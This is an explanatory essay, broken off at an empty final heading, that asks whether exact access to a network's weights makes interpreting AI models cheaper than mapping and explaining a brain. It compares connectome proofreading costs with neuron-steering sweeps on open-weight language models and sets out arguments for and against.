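# Does free access to every weight undo the connectomics comparison for interpretability?

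## Connectomes and what it costs to map one

A connectome is a map of every neuron in all or part of a nervous system, and of the synapses between them. Neurons are cells that carry signals along fine branches. At a synapse, a contact less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, one neuron releases chemicals that make the next one more or less likely to fire. In 1986, biologists published the first connectome, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The largest whole brain completely mapped so far is a fruit fly's, which has about 140,000. A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons and a human's about 86 billion.

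Descriptions of artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, use some of this vocabulary. These networks consist of simple units that take in numbers, combine them and pass on a result. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and an activation is the value a unit takes while the network processes a given input. Training adjusts the weights automatically over a very large number of examples. Because no engineer chooses the weights, a person can have all of them and still have no idea how the network works. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

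Interpretability research tries to explain such networks by studying their internal workings. Bottom-up interpretability starts from the smallest parts and works upward, while top-down interpretability starts from a behaviour or a concept and looks for signs of it inside the network. Bottom-up researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one task. They often make an intervention, a deliberate change to a unit, connection or activation, to see what else changes. Removing a part is called ablation. Single units are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Many researchers therefore work with features, patterns of activations that they take to stand for one concept each. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations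 as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

### The comparison

Connectomics now has a long enough record to use as a forecast. Researchers spent more than a decade mapping the worm's 302 neurons, and then nearly forty years getting from the worm to the fly (Zanichelli, Schons et al., *State of Brain Emulation*, 2025). The mouse is next, and most estimates put its cost in the billions of dollars. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a computer model of a mouse brain would need roughly as many adjustable numbers as a leading AI model of late 2025 had, which was around a trillion. So anyone who proposes to explain such an AI model from its parts upward should expect to need about as much time and money as mapping a mouse brain would take.

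Most of the budget for mapping a mouse connectome would pay people to check, piece by piece, whether a machine had traced the wiring correctly, so this argument need not depend on the price of microscopes. Neither a brain nor a trained network comes with a design document, and explaining a network from its parts also seems to need human judgement on each part. If human attention per part is the scarce resource in both cases, a faster way to read the parts would not be enough to make explaining the network feasible.

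Unlike someone mapping a brain, whoever holds an artificial network can read every weight and activation exactly, and make any intervention, at almost no cost. To judge how much this difference matters, it helps to separate two costs. Acquisition cost is the cost of getting an accurate description of a network's parts and connections, including correcting errors in it. Interpretation cost is the cost of turning an accurate description into a tested explanation of what the network does and why. Checking a machine's tracing of neurons takes skill and judgement, but it counts as acquisition here because it only produces a more accurate map.

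### From tissue to wiring diagram

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge mapped the worm almost entirely by hand. They cut worms into very thin sections, photographed them in an electron microscope, and followed each neuron from print to print with coloured pens. They had tried a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* puts the work at over ten years, and Zanichelli and colleagues put it at fifteen. Zanichelli's team estimates the cost at $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, or about $5 million for the whole map, which combines several worms.

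Later projects keep the same order of work and hand the tracing to software.

**Slicing and imaging.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out, and cut it up. Researchers want image points 10 to 20 nanometres a side, because the thinnest axons, the long output branches of neurons, are about 50 nanometres wide and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve details that small. Some groups cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and put each one in an electron microscope. Others scan the face of a block, shave off a thinner layer and scan again. The team behind the 2026 map of a male fly's nervous system used the second method on tissue cut into 66 pieces, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* by UKRI, the British public research funder. Seven microscopes ran for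 13 months and produced 160 trillion image points, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, the paper that presents the map.

One such microscope costs between half a million and ten million dollars, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest machines, which scan with 91 beams at once, would have to run day and night for about four years to image a mouse brain. The usual source for the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain is *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British health-research charity Wellcome on how to do it. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts the report's estimates into a budget with $300 million for imaging. Schons takes a figure of $200 million to $300 million from the Wellcome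 report.

**Segmentation.** Software first aligns the images, because even a small misalignment can make it lose a fine branch. It then segments them, which means deciding which image points belong to the same neuron. One established method is the flood-filling network, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The result still contains splits, where one neuron is broken into pieces, and merges, where two neurons are joined. Both are hard to avoid at this scale. An axon one millimetre long passes through about 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart, and a mistake in any of them can split it.

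Automated segmentation makes errors, but it made mapping whole fly brains possible. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, tracing by hand took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron in early dense reconstructions. At that rate, the female fly brain published in 2024 would have taken about 780 person-years. For a mouse brain, Payne estimates that alignment and segmentation would cost $400 million a year for two years, presumably nearly all of it for computing.

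People then proofread the software's output, repairing splits and merges. The female fly brain is the best-documented case. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report 139,255 neurons and around 33 person-years of proofreading. Fly laboratories began with the neurons they were interested in, and central teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, more than 76 laboratories and 287 researchers took part, along with volunteers from the public.

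To check the result, Dorkenwald and colleagues proofread 826 neurons again, and the two versions had an agreement score of 99.2% by volume. The connections are less complete than the neuron shapes. Software had found about 130 million synapses in the brain, each with a sending and a receiving side. Proofreaders had attached 94% of the sending sides to a proper neuron but only 45% of the receiving sides, most of which are on tiny twigs that had not been reattached. For most of their analyses, the team ignored any connection of fewer than five synapses to guard against spurious ones. Thirty-three person-years of work therefore produced a very good approximation of the wiring, whereas a file of weights has no missing connections.

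Mammalian brains are much harder to map. Proofreading just the local axon branches of one pyramidal neuron, a large and intricate cell of the mouse cortex, takes about 40 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at $400 with outsourced labour at $10 an hour, but laboratories that buy the service pay $500 to $1,000. In 2016 the American government began an effort to scan one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, at a cost of $100 million according to The New York Times (2025). By late 2025 proofreaders had finished about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in that cube.

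**Cell typing.** Finally, experts sort the neurons into types and label them. Dorkenwald and colleagues report more than 8,400 types in the female fly. For the central brain, they started with types from an earlier half-brain map. Cambridge Network's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* mentions a library of over 800,000 annotations, most of which were added after the bulk of the proofreading. Cost estimates rarely list cell typing separately. Payne includes annotation under proofreading, which slightly blurs the line between mapping and interpretation. Cell typing is the closest of the four steps to interpretation, because assigning two neurons to the same type is often a first guess that they do the same job.

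### Half an hour for a fly neuron, three hours for a mouse neuron

*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020) describes the earlier half-brain map, which holds around 25,000 neurons. Its proofreading is usually put at 50 person-years, or about four hours per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. The male fly map, which includes the nerve cord, holds 166,691 neurons and took 44 person-years, or about 32 minutes per neuron.

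| Map | Neurons | Proofreading, person-years | Hours per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a female fly's brain, 2020 | about 25,000 | about 50 | 4 |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | about 33 | 0.47 |
| Male fly nervous system, 2026 | 166,691 | about 44 | 0.53 |
| Mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate | 70 million | about 100,000 | 2.9 |

The two whole-fly figures agree well, and Schons separately gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. Only part of the drop from four hours to half an hour is real, because the half-brain volume also contained large portions of neurons cut off at its edges, which took work but are not counted among the 25,000.

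The mouse row is more doubtful. Its figure of nearly three hours per neuron is six times the fly's, but a small fraction of the 40 hours that a cortical pyramidal cell now takes. If every mouse neuron took 40 hours, the total would be 1.4 million person-years. Pyramidal cells are among the hardest cases and many mouse neurons are simpler, so the true figure for current methods should be well below that. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety research, cites the Wellcome roadmap for an estimate of 0.3 to 1 million person-years, or 9 to 29 hours per neuron. Wellcome's own key findings give a total of about 100,000 person-years.

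The most literal comparison with AI applies the same arithmetic to weights, although weights don't need proofreading. The female fly's map has 54.5 million synapses between its neurons, so its proofreaders spent a little over four seconds per synapse. At that rate, proofreading a trillion weights would take about 600,000 person-years, which is within the range for a mouse.

The dollar estimates vary more than the person-year estimates. In its key findings, Wellcome calls manual proofreading the step that takes the most time and money, but gives no dollar figure. Schons and Payne both use the Wellcome report to estimate $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. Asimov Press puts the whole map at $10 billion over about 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the Wellcome report's authors for proofreading costs that "could reach upwards of $1 billion", and Schons is an author of both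 that figure and the larger one.

Much of the disagreement about dollars probably comes from the disagreement about labour. Dividing $7 billion to $21 billion by 0.3 to 1 million person-years gives pay of $21,000 to $23,000 a year, close to the $10 an hour paid for outsourced proofreading. At the same pay, 100,000 person-years would cost about $2 billion, which is consistent with "upwards of $1 billion". Two labour estimates seem to be attributed to the same report, and each dollar figure matches one of them.

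The often-quoted share of the budget that goes to proofreading depends on which proofreading estimate is used. Payne puts it at more than 95%, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* at over 97%. Payne's itemized figures ($300 million for imaging, $800 million for segmentation, and $7 to $21 billion for proofreading) give 86% to 95%. If proofreading costs $2 billion, the share falls to about 65%. Proofreading is the largest item in every case, but 95% is the top of the range calculated from these figures.

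### Cheaper maps

Since proofreading dominates, most efforts to cut the bill go after it, from two directions.

One is better software, such as PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research. It generates many candidate ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second model, which covers a larger field of view and was trained on thousands of human-verified neuron reconstructions, then scores each candidate and rejects the implausible ones. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold gain in proofreading throughput on high-quality images, with the caveat that it must carry over to other datasets and kinds of microscope. Schons puts the resulting speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, as the 84-fold figure suggests, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years, or some $75 million at $10 an hour.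 At the older speed, it would take a little over 300,000 person-years, which lends some support to the larger of the two labour estimates.

Januszewski and Jain, of the Google team, write that adding synthetic neurons to the training data has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate, but that a fly brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

The other approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. In PRISM, a method from E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, genetic engineering makes each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins, which serves as a barcode. The researchers then soak the tissue in a gel that swells, so that a light microscope can resolve details that otherwise need an electron microscope, and stain for one marker after another. With 18 markers, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible barcodes. If two fragments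 on either side of a damaged section carry the same barcode, software can join them without tracing the path between them. Merges also become easier to catch, because a neuron's barcode should not change along its length.

A mouse has about 270 neurons for every one of those barcodes, so for now a match also has to rely on position. Payne expects later versions to distinguish millions or billions. Delivery is a harder problem because the genetic material has to reach nearly every neuron and the proteins have to spread evenly to the far ends of its branches. A good current virus, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5% to 20% of the cells in a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues state that barcoding cannot yet deliver a whole-brain connectome. Payne nonetheless forecast in December 2024 that PRISM would cut the cost of a mouse connectome at least 100-fold and produce one within five years.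 Most of that saving would come from proofreading, but light microscopes would also cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy, and segmentation would be 10 to 100 times cheaper.

The most optimistic estimate comes from Schons, who led the brain emulation report and writes that swelling gels, barcodes and PATHFINDER could together make a full mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse map at "low hundreds of millions" and that of later ones at tens of millions, assuming that software will do almost all the proofreading. The higher figure seems more carefully considered because it allows for buying the microscopes. Cutting Payne's budget a hundredfold gives a similar figure, $80 million to $220 million. But these forecasts come from people who want the project to happen, and Payne developed one of the methods.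 Groups now working on the mouse aim to map about 10 cubic millimetres, 2% or 3% of the brain.

Even so, the cost of mapping is clearly falling. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at $16,500 per neuron for the worm and about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. This rapid decline matters for any AI forecast based on the cost of brain maps.

### The share that free access would save

Payne's mouse budget ends with proofreading and has no line for working out what the wiring does. Because a map alone would not be enough, the Wellcome report recommends also recording activity or labelling molecules in many smaller pieces of mouse brain before they are mapped. That too is mostly data collection. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. The closest thing to a price for the next stage is Schons' guess of about $1 billion, with tenfold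 error bars, for a first convincing emulation of a mouse brain, meaning a computer model that reproduces its activity. Researchers would still have to explain how the emulation works.

The 95% figure cited in connectomics is proofreading's share of the cost of making a map. It is easily mistaken for acquisition's share of the cost of understanding a brain, which nobody has measured.

That second share is the one the AI comparison turns on. Let A be the acquisition cost, I the interpretation cost, and s the share of acquisition in the total:

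s = A / (A + I)

If acquisition becomes free, only I is left, which is the fraction 1 − s of the old total. The total therefore shrinks by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

With s = 0.95, the project costs a twentieth as much, and a job that looked hopeless may become routine. With s = 0.5, it costs half as much. With s = 0.3, the cost falls by only 30%, a factor of 1.43, and the forecast from connectomics barely changes. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a computation speeds up when only one part of it runs faster.

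People who think free access changes everything and people who think it changes little can both accept this formula, but they disagree about the value of s. They may also disagree about the formula's assumption that I stays the same when A falls to zero, since exact access could make explanations easier to test as well as parts easier to read.

The formula is very sensitive near the top of its range, where raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 turns a twentyfold saving into a hundredfold one. The value of s can also vary widely, even for brains. Suppose, purely for illustration, that explaining a mouse brain to some agreed standard would cost $500 million once the map existed. With a $10 billion map, s would be 0.95, and getting the map for free would make the whole project 21 times cheaper. With Schons' $100 million map, s would be 0.17, and getting the map for free would save a sixth of the total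 cost.

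## The view that free access removes the main cost

The optimistic answer is that s is close to 1. On this view, brains are hard to understand mostly because they are hard to access, so anyone who starts with every weight has already skipped most of the work. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah admits to knowing little about neuroscience but was struck by "how much easier my job is than a neuroscientist's". Olah lists six advantages and a bonus one, and urges researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible", but does not estimate how much work they save.

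### What a neuroscientist has to pay for

Neuroscientists can record from only some of an animal's neurons, have limited control over which ones, and can test only so many stimuli. In an artificial network, a researcher can record how every neuron responds to any number of inputs, without electrodes, microscopes or repeated sessions with live animals. Olah says it is not unusual for these recordings to cover millions of stimuli. They contain no noise, and a researcher who forgot to measure something can go back to the same neurons and find them unchanged. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, calls this "an embarrassment of data" in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. He says it can take neuroscientists five years to look at a handful of mouse neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within a few minutes.

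Exact weights make slicing, imaging, segmentation and proofreading unnecessary. They also provide information missing from a wiring diagram, which shows which neurons connect but does not directly show how strongly one neuron drives another, or whether it excites or inhibits it. Voss, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues (2021) imagine in *Visualizing Weights* that neuroscientists "might give a great deal" for the access to weights that people who study artificial networks have for free. They add that every activation and weight is easy to observe, but "the challenge lies in determining what those values represent".

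Artificial networks also contain exact copies of the same neuron. In a convolutional network, for many years the standard design for recognising images, the same small set of weights scans every part of the picture. A neuron that detects curves therefore has many identical copies, and a researcher has to study only one. Olah says this often cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014, have only about 1,000 distinct ones on a generous count. Brains also contain repeated neurons, but the copies are only similar, and experts have to find them. In the female fly, a cell type has about 17 neurons on average. Today's language models are not convolutional, but they apply the same neurons at every position in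 a text, so part of this reduction carries over.

To find out what a neuron responds to, a neuroscientist has to guess at stimuli and try them. A neuron that fires at pictures of dogs' heads may be responding to an ear, to fur, or to something else that tends to appear in the same pictures. With an artificial network, researchers can use a method called feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would change the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so a complete dog's head is good evidence of a dog-head detector, and a lone ear is evidence of an ear detector. Olah cautions that regularization, the constraints that keep such images looking natural, also shapes the picture. Neuroscientists have tried to borrow the method by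 optimising images for an artificial network that imitates a real neuron, but those images may contain things that excite only the imitation.

Intervening on a brain is possible but laborious. In optogenetics, neuroscientists genetically alter neurons so that light can switch them on or off. Switching artificial neurons on or off takes a few lines of code, and a researcher can also edit single connections. Olah's examples include deleting neurons in an image generator to remove trees and windows from its pictures, blinding a game-playing agent to one enemy while leaving its other skills intact, and rebuilding a large piece of a network by hand and putting it back in.

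Finally, researchers can all work on the same network, because everyone who downloads InceptionV1 gets an identical copy. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 447 of layer 4c detects cars. Neuroscientists can't all keep studying the same neurons, because no two brains have the same ones, probes have to come out, and animals die. Language models now have a similar shared record on the public site Neuronpedia, which hosts sets of features for open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, some from the companies' own researchers and some from outsiders. Experiments on networks also need no animals and no ethics board, although Olah thinks it is worth asking at what point networks might themselves deserve moral consideration.

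### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The essay drew on years of work on InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if researchers seriously studied individual neurons, and even individual weights. Their best-developed example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different angle. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

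Three of the seven are old methods from visual neuroscience. The team looked at which photographs made each neuron fire most, showed the neurons artificial curves of many angles and curvatures, and rotated images to check that the next neuron in the family started firing as one stopped. The other four depend on access that a neuroscientist lacks. Feature visualization reliably produced curves. The incoming weights showed how the network builds a curve detector out of simpler curve and line detectors, with strong positive connections arranged along the curve. The outgoing connections led to neurons that would use curves as input, such as circle and spiral detectors. Finally, the team set all the weights by hand according to their own account of the algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

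That last test is very demanding, and it is good evidence that free access can make interpretation easier too. With some changes, the same tests also worked on neurons that nobody had expected to find. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, and seem to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues wrote that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights".

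The researchers who studied InceptionV1 reported spending "thousands of hours" on individual neurons. If most of those hours went on the thousand or so neurons of early vision, each neuron took at least a couple of hours, compared with the half hour that a proofreader spends on a fly neuron. The main obstacle they reported was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Cammarata has since argued, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that mostly fixable problems, including InceptionV1's design, caused much of this trouble.

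### Pushing 442,368 neurons, one at a time

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), has 32 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 64 gigabytes and take about an hour and a half to download at 100 megabits per second, whereas imaging the male fly's nervous system took 13 months.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, running a model takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. For Qwen3-32B, that is about 64 billion operations per token. A fast AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed it would take 64 millionths of a second per token. Recording the activations requires no extra arithmetic because the chip computes them all anyway.

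By this estimate, Bau's figure of billions of signals in a few minutes is conservative. The smaller Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion weights and 442,368 neurons in its MLP layers, the parts of a language model that consist of ordinary neurons. It produces a billion neuron activations in about 2,260 tokens, or a few pages of text. A fast chip running at full speed could compute them in 0.04 seconds.

For the *Neuron Persona Library*, published in October 2026, Joshua Fonseca Rivera pushed every one of those neurons up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?" each time, which gave 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction. A push adds the neuron's output pattern to the signal that passes from layer to layer, at up to 1.25 times that signal's typical size. When a reply was incoherent, the program tried again with a weaker push, which brought the total to 1,891,603 replies of at most 160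 tokens each. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (3.9%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

An upper limit on the computing is

1,891,603 replies × 160 tokens × 16 billion operations ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

or about 80 minutes on one fast chip at full speed. Chips rarely get near full speed when they generate text, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of full speed the sweep would take about 13 hours, and if the chip rents for $3 an hour, it would cost $40. That works out at a ninth of a second per neuron.

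Reading the replies probably cost more than the pushing. Rivera had another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sort them into categories and score them for weirdness and coherence. If each judgement cost a tenth of a cent, which is only a guess, 1.9 million judgements would cost about $1,900, nearly 50 times as much as the pushing.

It is also unclear how much anyone learned about Qwen3-8B. Rivera used a single prompt, and no human has checked the labels. The historian Benjamin Breen, who built a similar library for a different model, warns in *Who does Talkie say it is?* that strong pushes can create behaviour outside the range of natural activations, and that labelling a reply does not establish what the neuron does. The sweep is therefore weak evidence about what the neurons are for, though it is strong evidence that intervening on every neuron takes few resources.

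Its results also qualify the idea that access is exact. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when Rivera altered only which runs the chip processed together, presumably because the chip then rounds its sums slightly differently. Of 580 clear personas that Rivera ran again in three arrangements, 536 reappeared. Olah's claim that there is no recording noise holds as long as the whole set-up stays the same, including which runs are processed together.

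Targeted interventions need even less equipment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, on questions about American state capitals, varying the strength of one neuron could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most examples. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, used a single Nvidia L4, a small data-centre chip, to look for a neuron that makes a chatbot character more distant. They compared activations on 16 handwritten replies, half guarded and half eager, and chose one of the model's 294,912 neurons. Pushing it raised one AI judge's average rating of distance from 1.17 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, while pushing random neurons in the same layer gave 1.50 to 1.83. The weights never change, so switching off the push restores the original model,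 whereas a neuroscientist cannot undo a lesion.

Before reaching their result, Chawla and Dhiman tried four neurons from a public catalogue, none of which produced the style they wanted. Their own early candidates either did little or made the character talk like a help desk. They could keep looking because each failed attempt took so little effort. Combinations are harder to search, since 442,368 neurons make almost 100 billion pairs.

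### Where access stops being free

All of this assumes that the researcher has the weights. The companies with the strongest models keep theirs private, and their customers see only what the model writes. An investment newsletter, *It's not you, it's your AI*, describes research that found, in each of several open-weight models, a single neuron that could switch the model's investment recommendations. According to the newsletter, an adviser who uses a closed model cannot change any such neuron and does not know which way the model leans. For the most capable models, only the developer's staff have free access. They also have the training data and the versions saved during training, which many open-weight releases leave out.

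Hardware is the next limit. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion weights, lists eight Nvidia Blackwell chips for a version that stores most weights in four bits. At that precision, the weights take up about 1.2 terabytes. The guide's sample command uses 16 chips across two machines. Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that runs large open models on shared hardware so that researchers without such machines can study them remotely.

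The cost of a full sweep grows faster than the model, because a larger model has more neurons to push and each push takes more computing. The 2.4-trillion-weight model uses about 95 billion of its weights for any one token, which reduces the computing per push. If it has as many weights per neuron as Qwen3-8B, it has about 130 million neurons, nearly twice as many as a mouse. The table gives rough costs, assuming the same number of retries and reply length as in Rivera's sweep.

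| Task | Operations | One chip at full speed | Cost at a tenth of full speed and $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every neuron in Qwen3-8B over a million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 seconds | 13 cents |
| Push every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and down | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 80 minutes | $40 |
| Push every neuron in the 2.4-trillion-weight model up and down | 1.7 × 10²² | 200 days | $140,000 |

Judging the replies for the large model at a tenth of a cent each would add about $570,000. A hobbyist could not afford these sums, but they are tiny next to the billions of dollars that most estimates give for a mouse connectome, which would not include any interventions. At a much smaller scale, Breen ran a 13-billion-weight model on an Apple computer and began with a random sample of 400 of its 547,840 neurons.

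Storage can run out before computing power does. At two bytes per activation, Qwen3-8B's neurons produce nearly 900 kilobytes per token, so recordings over a billion tokens would fill almost 900 terabytes. Researchers usually keep only the most extreme activations and recompute the rest as needed. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* presents a collection of this sort for Meta's Llama-3-8B. It holds the 32 text snippets that most strongly activated each of 458,752 neurons, more than 14 million snippets in all, and anyone can download it.

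### What the view predicts

If free access removes the main cost, researchers should come to understand artificial networks much faster and more cheaply than brains. Progress should depend more on the price of computing than on the wages of skilled annotators. It should also speed up as AI models take over the work, because a program can operate directly on an exact digital network. There are early signs that models can do some of this work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a paper which found that leading models can interpret and modify a network's raw weights when given them as text. Willison then got a model on a laptop to interpret weights in one of the paper's examples. A network that fits into a prompt is presumably very small, so these results fall far short of showing that a model can explain another of its own size.

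Free access should help neuroscience too. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analysis tools quickly find what they are looking for, and should test them on artificial networks. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Olah, suggests that these networks may even be a better way to study human minds, since "we can see everything that's happening inside them".

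Suppose explaining a large AI model from its parts is about as hard as explaining a mouse brain whose map costs $10 billion. If s is 0.99, the remaining work should cost about $100 million, not far above what interpretability has already received. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after a breakthrough in 2023, though researchers spread the money over many models and methods. In October 2026 *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay hopeful about Cammarata's results, still described the bottom-up study of networks as "very far from being solved".

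## The view that the cost moves to interpretation

The opposing view is that s is small. Its proponents accept that a network's weights are exact and that recording its activations takes almost no effort, but they doubt that this gets anyone far towards an explanation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron does simple arithmetic, but don't understand why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Even with no measurement problems left, such a physicist would still lack a theory of the weather.

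A complete description can make explanation harder. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) contrast connectomes with the drawings of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the anatomist who first traced pathways through stained brain tissue in detail. Cajal drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. A connectome includes all of them, which removes his selection bias but makes any one pathway hard to pick out. A file of weights has the same drawback because it doesn't mark which connections matter.

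### Under 100 lines of code

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can learn what those lines do. Training then sets the values of millions of weights. Anyone can inspect these values, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

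*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes an earlier case of this problem, in which Kording and Eric Jonas studied a microprocessor. They had all of its roughly 3,510 transistors and every connection. They ran three video games on it and applied common neuroscience tools, which did not reveal how the chip computes. But engineers understand that chip, so the result gives more reason to doubt the tools than to doubt that an explanation is possible.

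In their 2019 argument, Lillicrap and Kording go further and suggest that a short explanation may not exist. They treat understanding as a kind of compression, in which a person needs a description compact enough to grasp and use. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go, although people have long tried to write one in instruction books. Any short list would leave out a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording roughly estimate that there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games of Go. A hint that rules out half of the remaining games barely helps, because a player would need about 5,300 such hints to get down to one game.

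Trained networks seem to resemble Go. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier to understand. Their explanation is that most of the information in a network comes from the world, which is full of particulars. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children or clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a short summary has to leave them out. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure, but only because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering. Each neuron in a brain may be unique, with a history going back to the animal's birth.

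At a minute each, one person could go through the 100,000 numbers in about ten months of full-time work, which is a small job by the standards of connectomics. But the reader would learn almost nothing from a minute spent on one number, and that is a bigger obstacle than the length of the job.

Lillicrap and Kording infer that a network's learning rules are far easier to understand than what it has learned, and conjecture that the same holds for brains. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it redundant, which limits how complicated the inborn rules can be. They therefore advise connectomics researchers to focus more on large-scale anatomy and recurring wiring patterns, which genes probably specify, than on exactly which neuron connects to which.

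Artificial networks offer a test of this inference because engineers know their learning rule completely. The rule is usually some form of gradient descent. A program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. People can teach this rule and use it to build new networks, so it is easier to understand than its results. But the same rule can produce a Go player or a photo classifier, and knowing it does not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned. Even the general theory of what the rule does is unfinished. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the work so far and expresses the hope that the theory will one day explain how mechanisms develop during training. It calls current interpretability a largely qualitative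 science that relies on human judgement.

Watching the rule change particular neurons has been more useful. Cammarata followed one neuron in a language model as it went from detecting "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study learning, but a researcher still had to interpret the neuron.

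People who think free access removes the main difficulty have a good reply to the argument from balloons. An explanation could describe how a network stores and retrieves facts, and leave the facts themselves in the weights, where anyone can look them up. Lillicrap and Kording similarly separate compact principles from incompressible data. They also wrote that a useful intermediate language would let people construct powerful networks without training, and that nobody had such a language. Two years later, as *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes, Cammarata and colleagues had rebuilt a large piece of an image network by hand. It is only a piece, and nobody has done the same for a network that plays Go.

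The 2019 paper also concedes that understanding an ImageNet network must be "arbitrarily easier" than understanding a human brain, since researchers have all the information and can run any experiment. This is in tension with its suggestion that brains may have properties, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* raises a similar worry, citing work that suggests representations are denser and more tangled in artificial networks than in brains. If that is right, the value of I could be larger for an artificial network than for a brain of similar size, and free access would save less than the formula suggests.

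### A test that every trained network passes

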